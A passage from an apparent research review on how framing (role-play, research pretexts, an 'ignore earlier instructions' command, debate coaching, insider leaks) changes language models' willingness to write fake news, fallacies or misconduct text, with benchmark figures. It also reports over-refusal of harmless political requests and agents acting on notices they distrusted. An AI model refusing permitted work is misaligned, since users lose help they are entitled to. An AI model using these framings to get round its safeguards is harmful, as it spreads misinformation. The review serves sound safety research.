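Role-play and research framings were not unusually effective. Role-play succeeded slightly more often than the research framing, while the research framing produced slightly more harmful articles. For GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, the research framing had the lowest success rate of the five framings, at 72% to 74%.

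Placing unrelated news before the request worked about as well as role-play, so some of the gain from role-play may have little to do with the role. The articles were less harmful when the prompt began with unrelated news, possibly because the extra text confused the models. The success rate does not reflect this because it counts muddled and convincing articles equally.

The blunt command to ignore earlier instructions had the highest success rate on eight of the nine models. In an early trial by Hussain and colleagues, however, GPT-3.5 mostly refused such commands. The difference could come from the models or the tasks.

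The role-play prompts cast the model as someone with openly manipulative aims, such as a propagandist, but do not ask it to suppose that the false story is true. The research prompts also tell the model to disregard restrictions, so they overlap with the blunt command. None of the five framings is an insider or alternate-reality framing, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute the audit's ranking of those two.

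The appendix figures also need some caution. For Qwen3 30B and Llama 3 70B, the five rates average about ten points more than the jailbreak rate in the main results. Using the higher figures would raise the effect of jailbreaks on these models to about 27 points, still well below the effect of naming. For all nine models, the rates for the four motives also match the rates for four of the jailbreaks, in the same order, with 0.3 to 0.7 points added. Two unrelated ways of dividing the responses should not agree so closely, so at least one of the breakdowns may contain an error. Differences of two or three points between jailbreaks are therefore not very reliable.

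### Success and harmfulness

Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4) scored each fake article on eight scales, including how far it contradicted the original, how closely it resembled professional news and how strongly it urged readers to act. The average of the eight scores matched human rankings more closely than a single overall score did (rank correlation of 0.68 versus 0.52).

In Kaneko and colleagues' table, success is lowest for the named version and highest for the jailbreaks on all nine models. Harmfulness is highest for the named version on seven models and tied for highest on an eighth, while the plain and jailbreak versions have no consistent order. For GPT-5, the harmfulness scores are 3.3 for the named version, 2.9 for the plain one and 2.6 for the jailbreaks. The table contradicts two statements in the text of the paper, where they write that harmfulness rises from the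 named version to the plain one to the jailbreaks, and that success falls in the same order.

The requests that succeed least often seem to produce the most harmful articles when they do succeed. This could be partly a selection effect, because if only one in ten requests that name the task gets through, the resulting articles may come from unusual stories or unusually compliant responses. Averaged over all requests to GPT-5, with failures counted as zero, harmfulness is lowest when the request names the task, at about 0.3, compared with about 1.5 for the plain version and 2.0 under jailbreaks.

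### Regions and languages

The paper is also inconsistent about geography. In the abstract, the researchers describe defences as significantly weaker for English and for American topics, but in the body they report that the United States had the strongest defences and that English-speaking regions generally did better than others.

Independent evidence supports the version in the body. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) wrote 440 requests for false articles in eight languages, with blanks for the country or the people involved. They filled the blanks for 195 countries and kept most of each request the same. With requests in English, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the false article 65.6% of the time for the United States and 82.0% of the time for Yemen. Compliance also varied by language in a smaller run that native speakers labelled by hand. When requests were based on Nigerian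 claims, the same model complied with 69% of them in English and 100% in Nepali.

The gap between languages is not universal. Cuevas and colleagues found no meaningful difference between English, Spanish and Hindi for their GPT models. Kaneko and colleagues translated non-English stories and instructions into English and found no significant change in harmfulness. But their harmfulness score leaves out refused requests, so it can't show whether translation made the models refuse more often.

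### Does thin training data explain the weakness?

Kaneko and colleagues argue that safety work has neglected fake news. They used GPT-5 to classify the examples in seven public safety datasets, and found 1,397 related to fake news, 17,558 related to toxic language and 16,159 related to social bias. Toxic language therefore has about thirteen times as many examples as fake news. The paper reports the three counts as 0.33%, 4.20% and 3.87% of 417,787 examples, but the dataset sizes add up to 517,787, so the shares are closer to 0.27%, 3.39% and 3.12%.

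To test whether coverage affects refusals, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the fake news instructions to ask for toxic or socially biased text. Success rates differed from those for fake news by only 1.9 to 5.4 points, despite a thirteenfold difference in coverage. If coverage mattered a great deal, models would be much worse at refusing fake news than toxic language.

The direction of that difference is also uncertain. The researchers conclude that fake news is easier to elicit than toxic or biased text, but every difference in their table is negative, which by their definition means the opposite. As printed, the table is slight evidence against the coverage explanation. The definition may be a mistake, in which case the results weakly support that explanation.

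The datasets are also an imperfect guide to what the models learned. Two large training datasets supply 97% of the examples, and several of the others are tests, two of which have more examples of fake news than of toxic language. The companies behind GPT-5, Gemini and Claude do not publish their full safety data, which could have a very different balance between the two.

A more basic problem for the coverage explanation is that when a request openly asked for fake news, the same models failed to produce it about 80% to 90% of the time. Their training was therefore enough to teach them to refuse those requests. The explanation could still hold in a narrower form if the training data included many openly labelled requests and few unlabelled ones. Refusal cues would then matter as well as the amount of data.

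Khan and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that coverage matters, although for guard models, which are separate programs that screen prompts. They ran their requests through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The first two flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the English requests as unsafe, and the third flagged 42.6%. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to a new category for defamation, but other things changed between the versions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either. Requests that fitted none of the third version's categories, such as one for a false article about employment trends, could still pass. Adding a category is also not always enough. Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged only 6% of the English requests even though its instructions included an explicit rule against misinformation.

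Kaneko and colleagues did not vary any model's training data. The obvious test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of fake news examples, some labelled and some not, and then give every copy the same plain, named and framed requests. Without such a test, thin coverage remains a plausible contributor, but the case that it is the main cause is weak.

### What the models' internal states reveal

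Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognise its own fake articles. They gave the model a mixture of its fakes and the original news stories and asked it to classify them. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of fakes the model catches with how often it is right when it calls something fake. They put chance at 50. GPT-5 did best with 68.2, and the six open models scored between 56.3 and 62.0.

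For the open models, the researchers then used the internal states instead of the answers. These states are lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The researchers averaged them over each article and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the fakes from the originals. The probes scored between 66.0 and 82.6, higher than the model's own answers in every case. The largest gain was for DeepSeek 70B, from 62.0 to 82.6, and the smallest was for Llama 3 8B, from 56.3 to 66.0.

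Kaneko and colleagues take this as a sign that models internally recognise truth and falsehood better than their answers suggest. That is possible, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of this task, while the models answered without such training. More importantly, language models wrote all the fakes, and the originals all came from news outlets. A probe could do well by detecting machine-written prose, or the exaggerated tone that the instructions encouraged, without any information about truth. The simple classifiers in the 2025 health audit probably succeeded in much the same way.

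A better control would have each model write accurate articles from the same stories, so that the true and false texts shared a style. Training an ordinary text classifier on the articles would also help show how much the internal states add beyond the text.

Even if the probe did detect falsehood, that would not explain why the models complied. It works on a finished article, whereas a model usually refuses before writing one. A model's internal state can also contain information that doesn't affect its reply. To test whether what the probe detects influences refusal, researchers would have to measure the internal state while the model reads the request, then change that state and see whether the response changes.

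### Newer models

The nine models in JailNewsBench date from 2024 and 2025, and all have successors. The most useful newer comparison is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models in July 2026. It collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, removed those a fact-checking model had rated true, and asked the models for content that would spread the rest. A response counted as compliant only if it kept the claim at full strength or made it worse.

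| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% |

Newer models are not always safer on this test. Claude Opus 4.8 complied about 3% of the time, less often than its successor, Opus 5. These rates are not comparable with those in JailNewsBench, which uses different claims and a different definition of success. The models also had no web access, so they may have had no way of knowing that a recent claim was false.

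The benchmark used four framings, none of which mentioned disinformation. They ranged from a simple request for a social media post to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. The simple request had the highest compliance across models, even though jailbreak framings are meant to increase compliance. This may be because a short request shows no sign of bad intent, while an elaborate role can look manipulative. Quelle and colleagues did not test this explanation or include a version that named the task as disinformation.

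Developers' own tests give much better results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Half the prompts were harmful and half legitimate. In longer simulations of influence operations, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The near-perfect scores in the main test would fit the low success of named requests in JailNewsBench if the harmful prompts were fairly overt, but Anthropic's post does not include the prompts.

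Models with low compliance rates can also refuse harmless requests. Quelle and colleagues gave the models harmless political claims as a control and found that many of the safer models avoided writing political posts in general, so part of their apparent resistance to disinformation was over-refusal.

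## How teaching, political and verdict framings move refusal in 2026 models

DeflectBench, Kanke's test of requests for rhetorical fallacies, shows how much political content can increase refusals, an effect also seen on InfoOps Bench. Adding one sentence about a political campaign raised GPT-5.5's refusals from a third of the requests to all of them. Presenting the same task as debate coaching reduced its refusals to zero.

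Almost all of the coaching responses named the trick they demonstrated, which is roughly what a debate coach should do, although the result looks like an ordinary jailbreak. Part of the framing effect may therefore come from rules that developers chose deliberately, under which a model does more for a teacher or a novelist than for someone who announces a plan to deceive. This explanation fits DeflectBench fairly well but insider framings badly. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that some apparent framing effects come from changes in what the user asked for.

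### Seven framings of one task

Kanke asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 to deflect a claim, which means responding without addressing its substance. The prompts covered three kinds of deflection: whataboutism, which points to someone else's wrongdoing; ad hominem arguments, which attack the person who made the claim; and red herrings, which change the subject.

The 80 claims are divided equally among true statements, widely shared opinions, contested opinions and false statements. The seven framings use 15 prompt templates in total. Each model received every combination of claim and template five times. Of the 24,000 attempts across all models, 23,990 produced a valid response. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, judged the responses without seeing the prompts or knowing which model had written them.

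| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Debate coaching | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stated wish to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Free choice among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Evasion, no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
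| Evasion, no fallacy named, political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, so framing could not lower their refusal rates, and even openly stating manipulative intent barely raised them. Almost all of the change in refusal rates came from Claude and GPT-5.5.

The political framing gives the cleanest comparison because it adds only one sentence, about running a campaign, to the plain request. When the prompt named no fallacy, that sentence raised GPT-5.5's refusals from 2.0% to 90.8%. Random variation between attempts can't explain a jump this large, because GPT-5.5 refused either all five attempts or none for about 92% of claim-template combinations.

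The coaching framing is harder to interpret because any of its three changes could have removed the refusals. It gives the model a role, mentions students who want to recognise manipulation, and asks for an example of a deflection instead of one to use. Kanke therefore treats the results as sensitivity to the structure of the whole request, without attributing them to any single part.

### What the plain refusals were about

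The overall refusal rates of Claude and GPT-5.5 for plain requests come mostly from one fallacy, the personal attack. Claude refused 96.5% of plain requests for a personal attack but few of the others. GPT-5.5 refused 89.5% of those for personal attacks, 3.5% for whataboutism and 5.5% for red herrings. The coaching framing therefore mostly removed refusals to write personal attacks.

| Framing | Personal attack | Whataboutism | Red herring |
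|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 96.5% | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Political campaign | 100.0% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Stated wish to manipulate | 100.0% | 9.0% | 89.5% |
| Debate coaching | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The high refusal rate for the personal-attack prompts may be partly a response to the named target, since they are the only plain prompts that name a fictional opponent. But a named target isn't enough to cause a refusal, because the free-choice framing names the same opponent and Claude refused it less than 1% of the time. Given that choice, Claude wrote personal attacks more often than either alternative, and it added disclaimers that undercut the argument to about three quarters of its free-choice responses.

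The results in the whataboutism column are stranger. Models refused users who admitted wanting to manipulate an opponent slightly less often than users who gave no reason, but they refused users who mentioned a campaign more than five times as often. It is hard to think of a sensible policy that would treat running for office as so much more suspicious than openly planning to manipulate someone.

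### How much the claim mattered

Refusal rates varied much less from claim to claim. Averaged over all models and prompts, they ranged from 19.3% for the least refused claim to 30.3% for the most refused. Models refused true statements 27.1% of the time and false ones 25.5%. Kanke concludes that refusal depends on the surface features of a request rather than on the claim.

Averaged over the four models, refusal rates ranged from about 0.2% under the coaching framing to 46.3% under the political campaign framing. Framing therefore moved refusal about four times as much as the claim did, since the spread between claims, averaged over the same models, was 11 points. GPT-5.5's 100-point swing isn't comparable with these averages because it is the largest change in a single model.

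The choice of claims also limits the conclusion. The false claims include "Madrid is the capital of France" and "Shakespeare wrote *War and Peace*." Neither is likely to hurt anyone, so a model that weighed harm carefully would have little reason to treat them differently. DeflectBench shows that refusal is insensitive to differences among mostly harmless claims, but not that a model would treat a false claim about vaccines like one about Shakespeare.

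Claude's refusals depended to some extent on the claim. It refused 54.3% of requests about true statements and 38.7% of those about contested opinions. In eight responses it gave the claim's truth as its reason for refusing, which no other model did. Kanke describes this pattern as the opposite of what a filter for harmful content would produce. That description seems wrong for misinformation, because helping someone evade a true statement damages the truth more than helping them evade a false one.

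### Labelled compliance

Under the coaching framing, labelled compliance made up between 89.2% and 99.1% of each model's responses. The fallacy's name in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the labelling by itself, because the plain prompts also named the fallacy, and DeepSeek and Grok almost never repeated the name when they answered those.

This makes the effect of coaching look quite different. The table below adds the share of responses that contained a fallacy with neither a label nor a substantial disclaimer, averaged over the three fallacies.

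| Model | Refused, plain | Refused, coaching | Unmarked fallacy, plain | Unmarked fallacy, coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 2.2% |

Coaching reduced unmarked fallacies on all four models, including the two whose refusals it removed. GPT-5.5, for example, was more likely to produce an unmarked fallacy without the coaching framing. DeepSeek's 12.0% under coaching comes mostly from personal attacks, 30% of which it left unmarked.

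Whether labelled compliance is a safety failure depends partly on the standard. Modi and colleagues excused clearly marked content, and by that rule almost all the coaching responses are safe. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, told the judge models that calling the requested material "educational" does not change the fact that the response supplied it. By that rule, the coaching framing eliminated refusal almost completely.

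For the coaching requests in DeflectBench, the first standard seems more reasonable. A student can't learn to spot whataboutism without seeing examples. Most people could write these themselves, so a refusal would have delayed a dishonest debater by only about a minute while denying an honest teacher a useful answer.

The usual reply is that a user can copy the content without the label. How much that matters depends on the content. Readers can judge an unlabelled red herring about football for themselves, because it is just a weak argument, but they may have no way to detect that an unlabelled clinical trial was invented. Results about labelled fallacies are therefore no reason to think that labelled fake evidence is harmless.

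Even a one-word heading could also have counted as a label, with no explanation of why the argument is bad, because the judges only required a response to name the fallacy just before or after using it. Kanke suggests that developers could use labels as an easy signal for monitoring. The paper leaves open whether labelled fallacies do less harm than unmarked ones, and it includes no human check of the judges' classifications.

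### Contexts that developers permit

The permitted-contexts explanation is that training teaches models to allow otherwise prohibited content in some contexts. If so, a framing can change which response is right, and a model that complies with a framed request may be working as intended.

The best public evidence that developers intend framing to affect refusals is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It states that a model may sometimes provide information that it "would refuse to provide in a different framing". For example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. OpenAI admits that a thief could use the second answer and calls the arrangement "not ideal", but considers it impractical to withhold any knowledge that might have a bad use.

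A stated bad purpose has the opposite effect. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit aim, even if they would give the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse that aim. If the aim is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should not ask users to explain themselves before deciding whether to help.

The rules on teaching come close to requiring labelled compliance. In one example, a user wants to see a piece of extremist propaganda and learn why it is harmful. The approved response quotes a slogan, marks it as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. A response that gives the same slogan without critical comment breaks the rule. This standard is stricter than DeflectBench's, under which naming the fallacy was enough.

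OpenAI tells its models to help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. Its rule against lying is a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's example is a writer who asks for invented government statistics for a satirical news article. A model that complies does not break these rules, but a judge that checks only for false statements would count the response as a successful attack.

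OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and users cannot override rules at the highest level, called root, whatever context they give. A recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group remains forbidden even with a disclaimer, and the ban on detailed instructions for making dangerous drugs has no exception for historical or educational questions. The rule against manipulating the political views of particular people or groups is also at root level. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to change the user's own mind, and OpenAI warns in a note that if the model tailored its persuasion to the user, anyone could pose as the person they want to manipulate.

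Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. It writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and that it wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out suitable rules for itself. A model trained this way should also respond to context, but outsiders find it harder to check whether a particular response was what Anthropic intended.

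### How well the explanation fits

The permitted-contexts explanation accounts for the broad pattern in DeflectBench. Refusals fell when the purpose was teaching and mostly rose when the user admitted wanting to manipulate someone. The labels also fit this explanation, because a teaching context calls for them.

GPT-5.5's reaction to politics fits less well. OpenAI allows its models to write political persuasion for a broad audience, such as a speech supporting a candidate, although its separate usage policies prohibit campaigning and may have influenced training. But GPT-5.5 refused every campaign-framed request for a named fallacy, even when the topic was the capital of Japan or the depth of Lake Baikal. This looks more like a learned reaction to the mention of a campaign than a judgement about political manipulation, and Kanke also favours an explanation based on refusal cues.

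Jordan provides further evidence that a good purpose doesn't always reduce refusal. In a side experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 received 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. It refused 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of those that would serve the user, a difference well within chance. The experiment covered only one small model, and a kind motive differs from a recognised setting such as a classroom. Still, if models weighed purposes carefully, some difference should have appeared.

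Insider framings are the hardest to explain by permitted contexts. OpenAI's rules let a user set aside the default of honesty only by explicit instruction. Asking for a story set in an imaginary world arguably counts as one, but presenting a false claim as the content of a leaked report does not, because the user offers the claim as true. The right response is then to correct the claim or express doubt. Permitted contexts may therefore explain why alternate-reality framings work, but not why leaked-document prompts succeeded in the 2025 audit, unless the imagined-world instruction that probably accompanied them was responsible.

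OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its published rules, which also change over time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". This bears on insider framings, but the update came too late to have shaped GPT-5.5 as Kanke tested it. A match between a rule and a model's behaviour is at most weak evidence that the rule caused the behaviour, since a model could behave the same way by reacting to the word "students".

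### Asking whether an act is acceptable

The coaching framing changed both the user's purpose and the requested product. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) comes closer to changing only the product. It uses an existing set of 270 research scenarios, each with one legitimate request and four requests for help with misconduct, ranging from blatant to well disguised. Eight models answered all 1,350 requests and, in separate conversations, judged whether fulfilling each one would be misconduct.

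The models identified 92% of the misconduct requests but refused only 58%. The gap was widest for the best-disguised requests, where they identified 91% and refused 33%. Failure to recognise misconduct therefore can't explain most of the failures to refuse. Models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with 5.9% of the requests it had identified as misconduct, while GPT-4o went along with 72.5% of those it had identified.

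The 92% recognition figure should be discounted somewhat, because the models also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate requests. Part of it may reflect a general tendency to say yes when asked whether something is misconduct. The separate conversations are another limitation, as Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge. A model that can identify a violation when asked may not do so while drafting a methods section.

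To find out what affects refusal, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite requests, changing one feature at a time. They selected 50 requests for each of four features. Claude refused to rewrite 40 of the 200, and checks removed another 44 in which the edit had failed or altered something else. All eight models then responded to both versions of the remaining 116 requests.

| Change to the request | Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
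|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable, not for help with it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| States the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Gives better writing as the goal, not misleading readers | 13 | 44% | 41% |

The models still identified at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct. Since they already recognised most misconduct in the original wording, better recognition probably explains little of the 36-point rise in the first row.

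A simpler explanation is that the new version asks for a judgment rather than the text itself. A helpful model will write a misleading methods section if a user asks for one, but will say no if asked whether writing it would be acceptable. The judges decided whether each response refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct, so they presumably counted a plain "no" as a refusal. The refusal rate could therefore rise without the model becoming more cautious.

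The second row is more informative about caution, because the user still wants the misleading text and is only more open about what it conceals. That openness raised refusals by 16 points. Kaneko and colleagues also found that models refuse far more often when users say their goal is fake news, although the effect here is smaller.

Meguimtsop and Acuna give a 95% interval of about 30 to 42 points for the first change. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the 256 comparisons come from only 32 different requests. The sample also leaves out whatever Claude declined to rewrite, which may well have been the more blatant cases.

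In a final experiment, the researchers kept the requests unchanged but instructed the model to assess each one before responding. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6%. A reminder of ten principles of research conduct worked about as well. These results suggest that models often have the knowledge they need to refuse but don't apply it unless prompted to. Llama 4 Maverick was a partial exception, refusing only 31% of the best-disguised requests even with the instruction to assess them.

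### Changing what the answer must deliver

Jordan studied door-in-the-face, a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for less. People are somewhat more likely to grant the smaller request after refusing the larger one. Nine models each received 60 small requests for a negative verdict, such as naming the most complacent advertising agency. In one condition, the model had first refused an extreme version of the request, such as ranking every agency and insulting anyone who disagreed.

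Asking for a verdict after the model had refused a larger request had opposite effects on different models. Claude Opus 5 gave a verdict 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.8% to 43.3%. Opening with a harmless question on the same topic lowered compliance on every model, by about 18 points on average. Refusal therefore depends on the earlier conversation as well as the request, so researchers who test a framing partway through a conversation need a direct request in a new conversation as a control.

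The gain did not carry over to requests that models had refused on public safety tests, where no model became significantly more compliant. Jordan suggested this may be because most of those requests were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas a verdict is only an opinion in prose.

Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for usable content, and had a model rewrite each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The tested models received each new version four times and never refused in 263 of the 265 cases. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 cases would be expected to have no refusals by chance. A stricter count, which held disagreements between the judges against the new version, gave 257.

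An effect this large is very unlikely to be chance, but it is not a framing effect in the usual sense, because the user no longer receives the same thing. The original requests also came from the harmless and controversial parts of the tests, not the clearly harmful part. Jordan notes that there was no control set of rewrites that changed the wording but still asked for usable content. Without one, some of the improvement could come from the cleaner wording of a model-written request.

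### Requests to confirm a false claim

Asking for a judgement raised refusals in one rewriting study, while asking for an explanation removed them in the other. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the studies score replies. If a user asks whether it is acceptable to hide a result and the model says it isn't, Meguimtsop and Acuna would most likely count a refusal, while Jordan's judges would count compliance because the model answered the question. In both studies, the model can be both helpful and honest when the user wants an assessment, but has to choose between the two when the user wants it to produce something misleading.

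The same distinction applies to false claims. Jordan's scoring instructions give the example of a user who asks how much lemon juice cures cancer. Replying that no amount does counts as compliance, because the user wanted information and received it. If the user had asked for an article promoting the cure, the same correction would count as a refusal, because the model didn't write the article.

A prompt that asks a model to confirm a false claim is a request for assessment. The model can answer it fully by saying that the claim is false, so its performance should be judged by whether the answer is correct, not by how often it refuses. When a prompt asks for citations or a persuasive post in support of the claim, a correction doesn't give the user what they requested. Other things being equal, such a prompt should yield more misinformation than a request for confirmation, whatever story surrounds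 it.

Neither study tested this directly. One used questions about research ethics and the other used opinions about institutions, and a model may be better at recognising misconduct than at spotting a false claim about recent events. A proper test would ask for either a verdict or an article on the same false claim, each with and without a story about a leak. If the story made models more likely to endorse the claim in a verdict, that would suggest they had treated it as evidence. If the story affected only the articles, the models might still have rejected the claim and simply written what the user wanted.

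## Whether models believe an insider source or only play along

When a prompt attributes a false claim to a leaked report, the model may accept the report as evidence and treat the claim as true, or it may recognise that the claim is false and write what the user wants anyway. Both probably happen. Models are more likely to endorse a false claim when a prompt credits it to an expert, but they also write and act on material that they rate as untrustworthy. For the familiar health myths in the 2025 leaked-document audit, it seems more likely that the models recognised the claims as false and complied anyway, although none of the studies below directly tests the leak framing.

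### What each explanation predicts

If a model believes the leaked claim, giving it a way to check the facts should reduce the misinformation. Asking it afterwards whether the claim is true should also weaken the effect of the insider framing, because the question prompts a check that the model had skipped. If the model is only playing along, neither step should help much, because it would write the article even though it would call the claim false when asked.

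Access to facts is a cleaner test of whether a model believes a source than asking it whether a claim is true, because asking can change what the model does without giving it new information. Refusals rose, for example, when Meguimtsop and Acuna instructed models to assess each request first. A model may also not assess a claim at all until prompted, in which case it neither believes the claim nor knowingly plays along.

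Another test is to change the source and keep the claim fixed. A model that treats a leak as evidence should respond more to a strong source than to a weak one. How much more depends on what it already knows, as the standard rule for updating on evidence shows:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of such a report if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a leaked report is ten times as likely to exist if a claim is true as if it is false. The report would raise the claim's probability from 1% to about 9%, or from 30% to about 81%. Language models may not reason this way, but if they treat sources as evidence, a leak should raise their confidence in an obscure claim more than in a famous myth, which starts with a lower probability.

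### Acting on notices a model has rated untrustworthy

*Beyond Belief* provides the clearest evidence that a model can distrust a claim and still act on it. The researchers used two OpenAI models to generate 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Some requested login details or a payment, and others announced a change to a schedule, location or procedure. Five models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice requested, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

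| Model | Harmful action, no rating step | Harmful action after rating | Harmful action when the rating was 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

On every model except Qwen, each extra point on the credibility scale multiplied the odds of a harmful action by between 2.3 and 16.9. But changing the user's request had a larger effect than changing the notice's credibility. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to deal with it appropriately, the rate of harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. When the researchers added obvious signs of a scam, average credibility fell by almost a full point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

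This is roughly what we would expect if the models were writing to order, because they mostly did what the user told them. In the forwarding result, legitimate actions also fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less active in general rather than more careful about falsehoods.

The rating step reduced harmful actions by 15 points on average, with a reduction of 27 points for notices about credentials and payments but only 7 for the others. Models may therefore often fail to assess a notice unless something prompts them to. Gemini refused every request for credentials or money but acted on 48% of the other notices, even though it had rated their credibility at only 1.70 on average. It seems to have reacted more to the danger of the action than to the falsehood of the notice.

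Carrying out an instruction is different from writing an article, and four of the five models are small and open. Following the user's instruction can also be reasonable, because a model can't check whether a fictional organisation has moved a meeting. The experiment still shows that a harmful response is poor evidence that the model accepted the claim behind it.

Another result from *Beyond Belief* seems to count against a large general effect of framing, but it is only weak evidence about misinformation. Four models wrote narratives under instructions that ranged from slightly slanted to openly manipulative. GPT-4o mini judged 75.3% of the mildest texts both believable and shareable, compared with 76.0% of the middle group and 76.6% of the most manipulative. These figures cover only texts that the models had already written, so they can't show whether framing changed refusals, and none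 of the instructions tested an insider framing. Two annotators also examined 150 of the accepted texts and classed 114 as true and none as verifiably false.

### False advice in clinical notes

A study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, is a better test of acceptance because it asked models directly whether medical statements were correct. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts in *Can Medical AI Lie?*, but press accounts of the main percentages agree closely.

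The false statements came from three collections: real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports an overall rate of about 32%.

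The collections contained different falsehoods, so the source may not explain the 37-point gap, despite that headline. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, a fairly obscure error in an otherwise genuine document. The Reddit collection consisted of common myths, which were probably debunked in the models' training data. The gap fits the prediction that sources matter more for obscure claims, but it would also appear if the source had no effect and models had simply learned more about common myths.

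The study's ten rhetorical framings allow a closer comparison because they presented the same statements in different ways. Medical Brief reports that an expert's endorsement raised acceptance from 32% to 34.6%, and a warning that ignoring the advice could be disastrous raised it to 33.9%. These effects are small, although Science-Based Medicine calls them dramatic. The wording of the question may also have contributed. In the examples Science-Based Medicine prints, the question in the neutral prompt is whether the text contains anything incorrect, while in the endorsed version it is whether the statement is correct. A model that tends to answer yes would accept more false statements under the endorsed version even if it ignored the endorsement.

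Most of the other framings made models more sceptical. Saying that many people supported a statement cut acceptance by almost 20 points. Models may have learned to associate such appeals with bad arguments, and they could have learned a similar association for secret documents and suppressed truths, which are common in conspiracy writing. An insider framing might therefore make a model less likely to accept a claim but more likely to write about it.

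Acceptance rates varied far more between models than between framings. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the weakest models accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none because it refused to answer in almost every case. The models had to accept or reject each statement outright, so a doubtful answer could count as full acceptance.

### Tests that vary the claimed source

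Persuasion became a prominent explanation for jailbreaks in 2024, when Zeng and colleagues published *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They rewrote harmful requests using techniques from research on human persuasion, such as appeals to authority. A high success rate shows that the rewritten requests work, but not that the model has accepted anything. To test for acceptance, researchers need to measure which claims the model labels as true.

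*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attached endorsements to answers and varied the endorser's expertise. When the endorsed answer was wrong, the loss of accuracy grew from 1.9 points with the least expert endorser to 35.6 points with the most expert. Models also became more confident in their errors. Models trained to reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

*Who Endorsed It?* is good evidence that models defer to sources, because a model that was only playing along would have no obvious reason to be swayed more by endorsers with more expertise. However, a model may also take an endorsement as a hint about the answer the user wants, and a famous expert's endorsement may be a stronger hint than a student's. Researchers could test for this by having the user express doubt about the source. If the endorsement still shifted the answer, the model would more plausibly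 be treating it as evidence.

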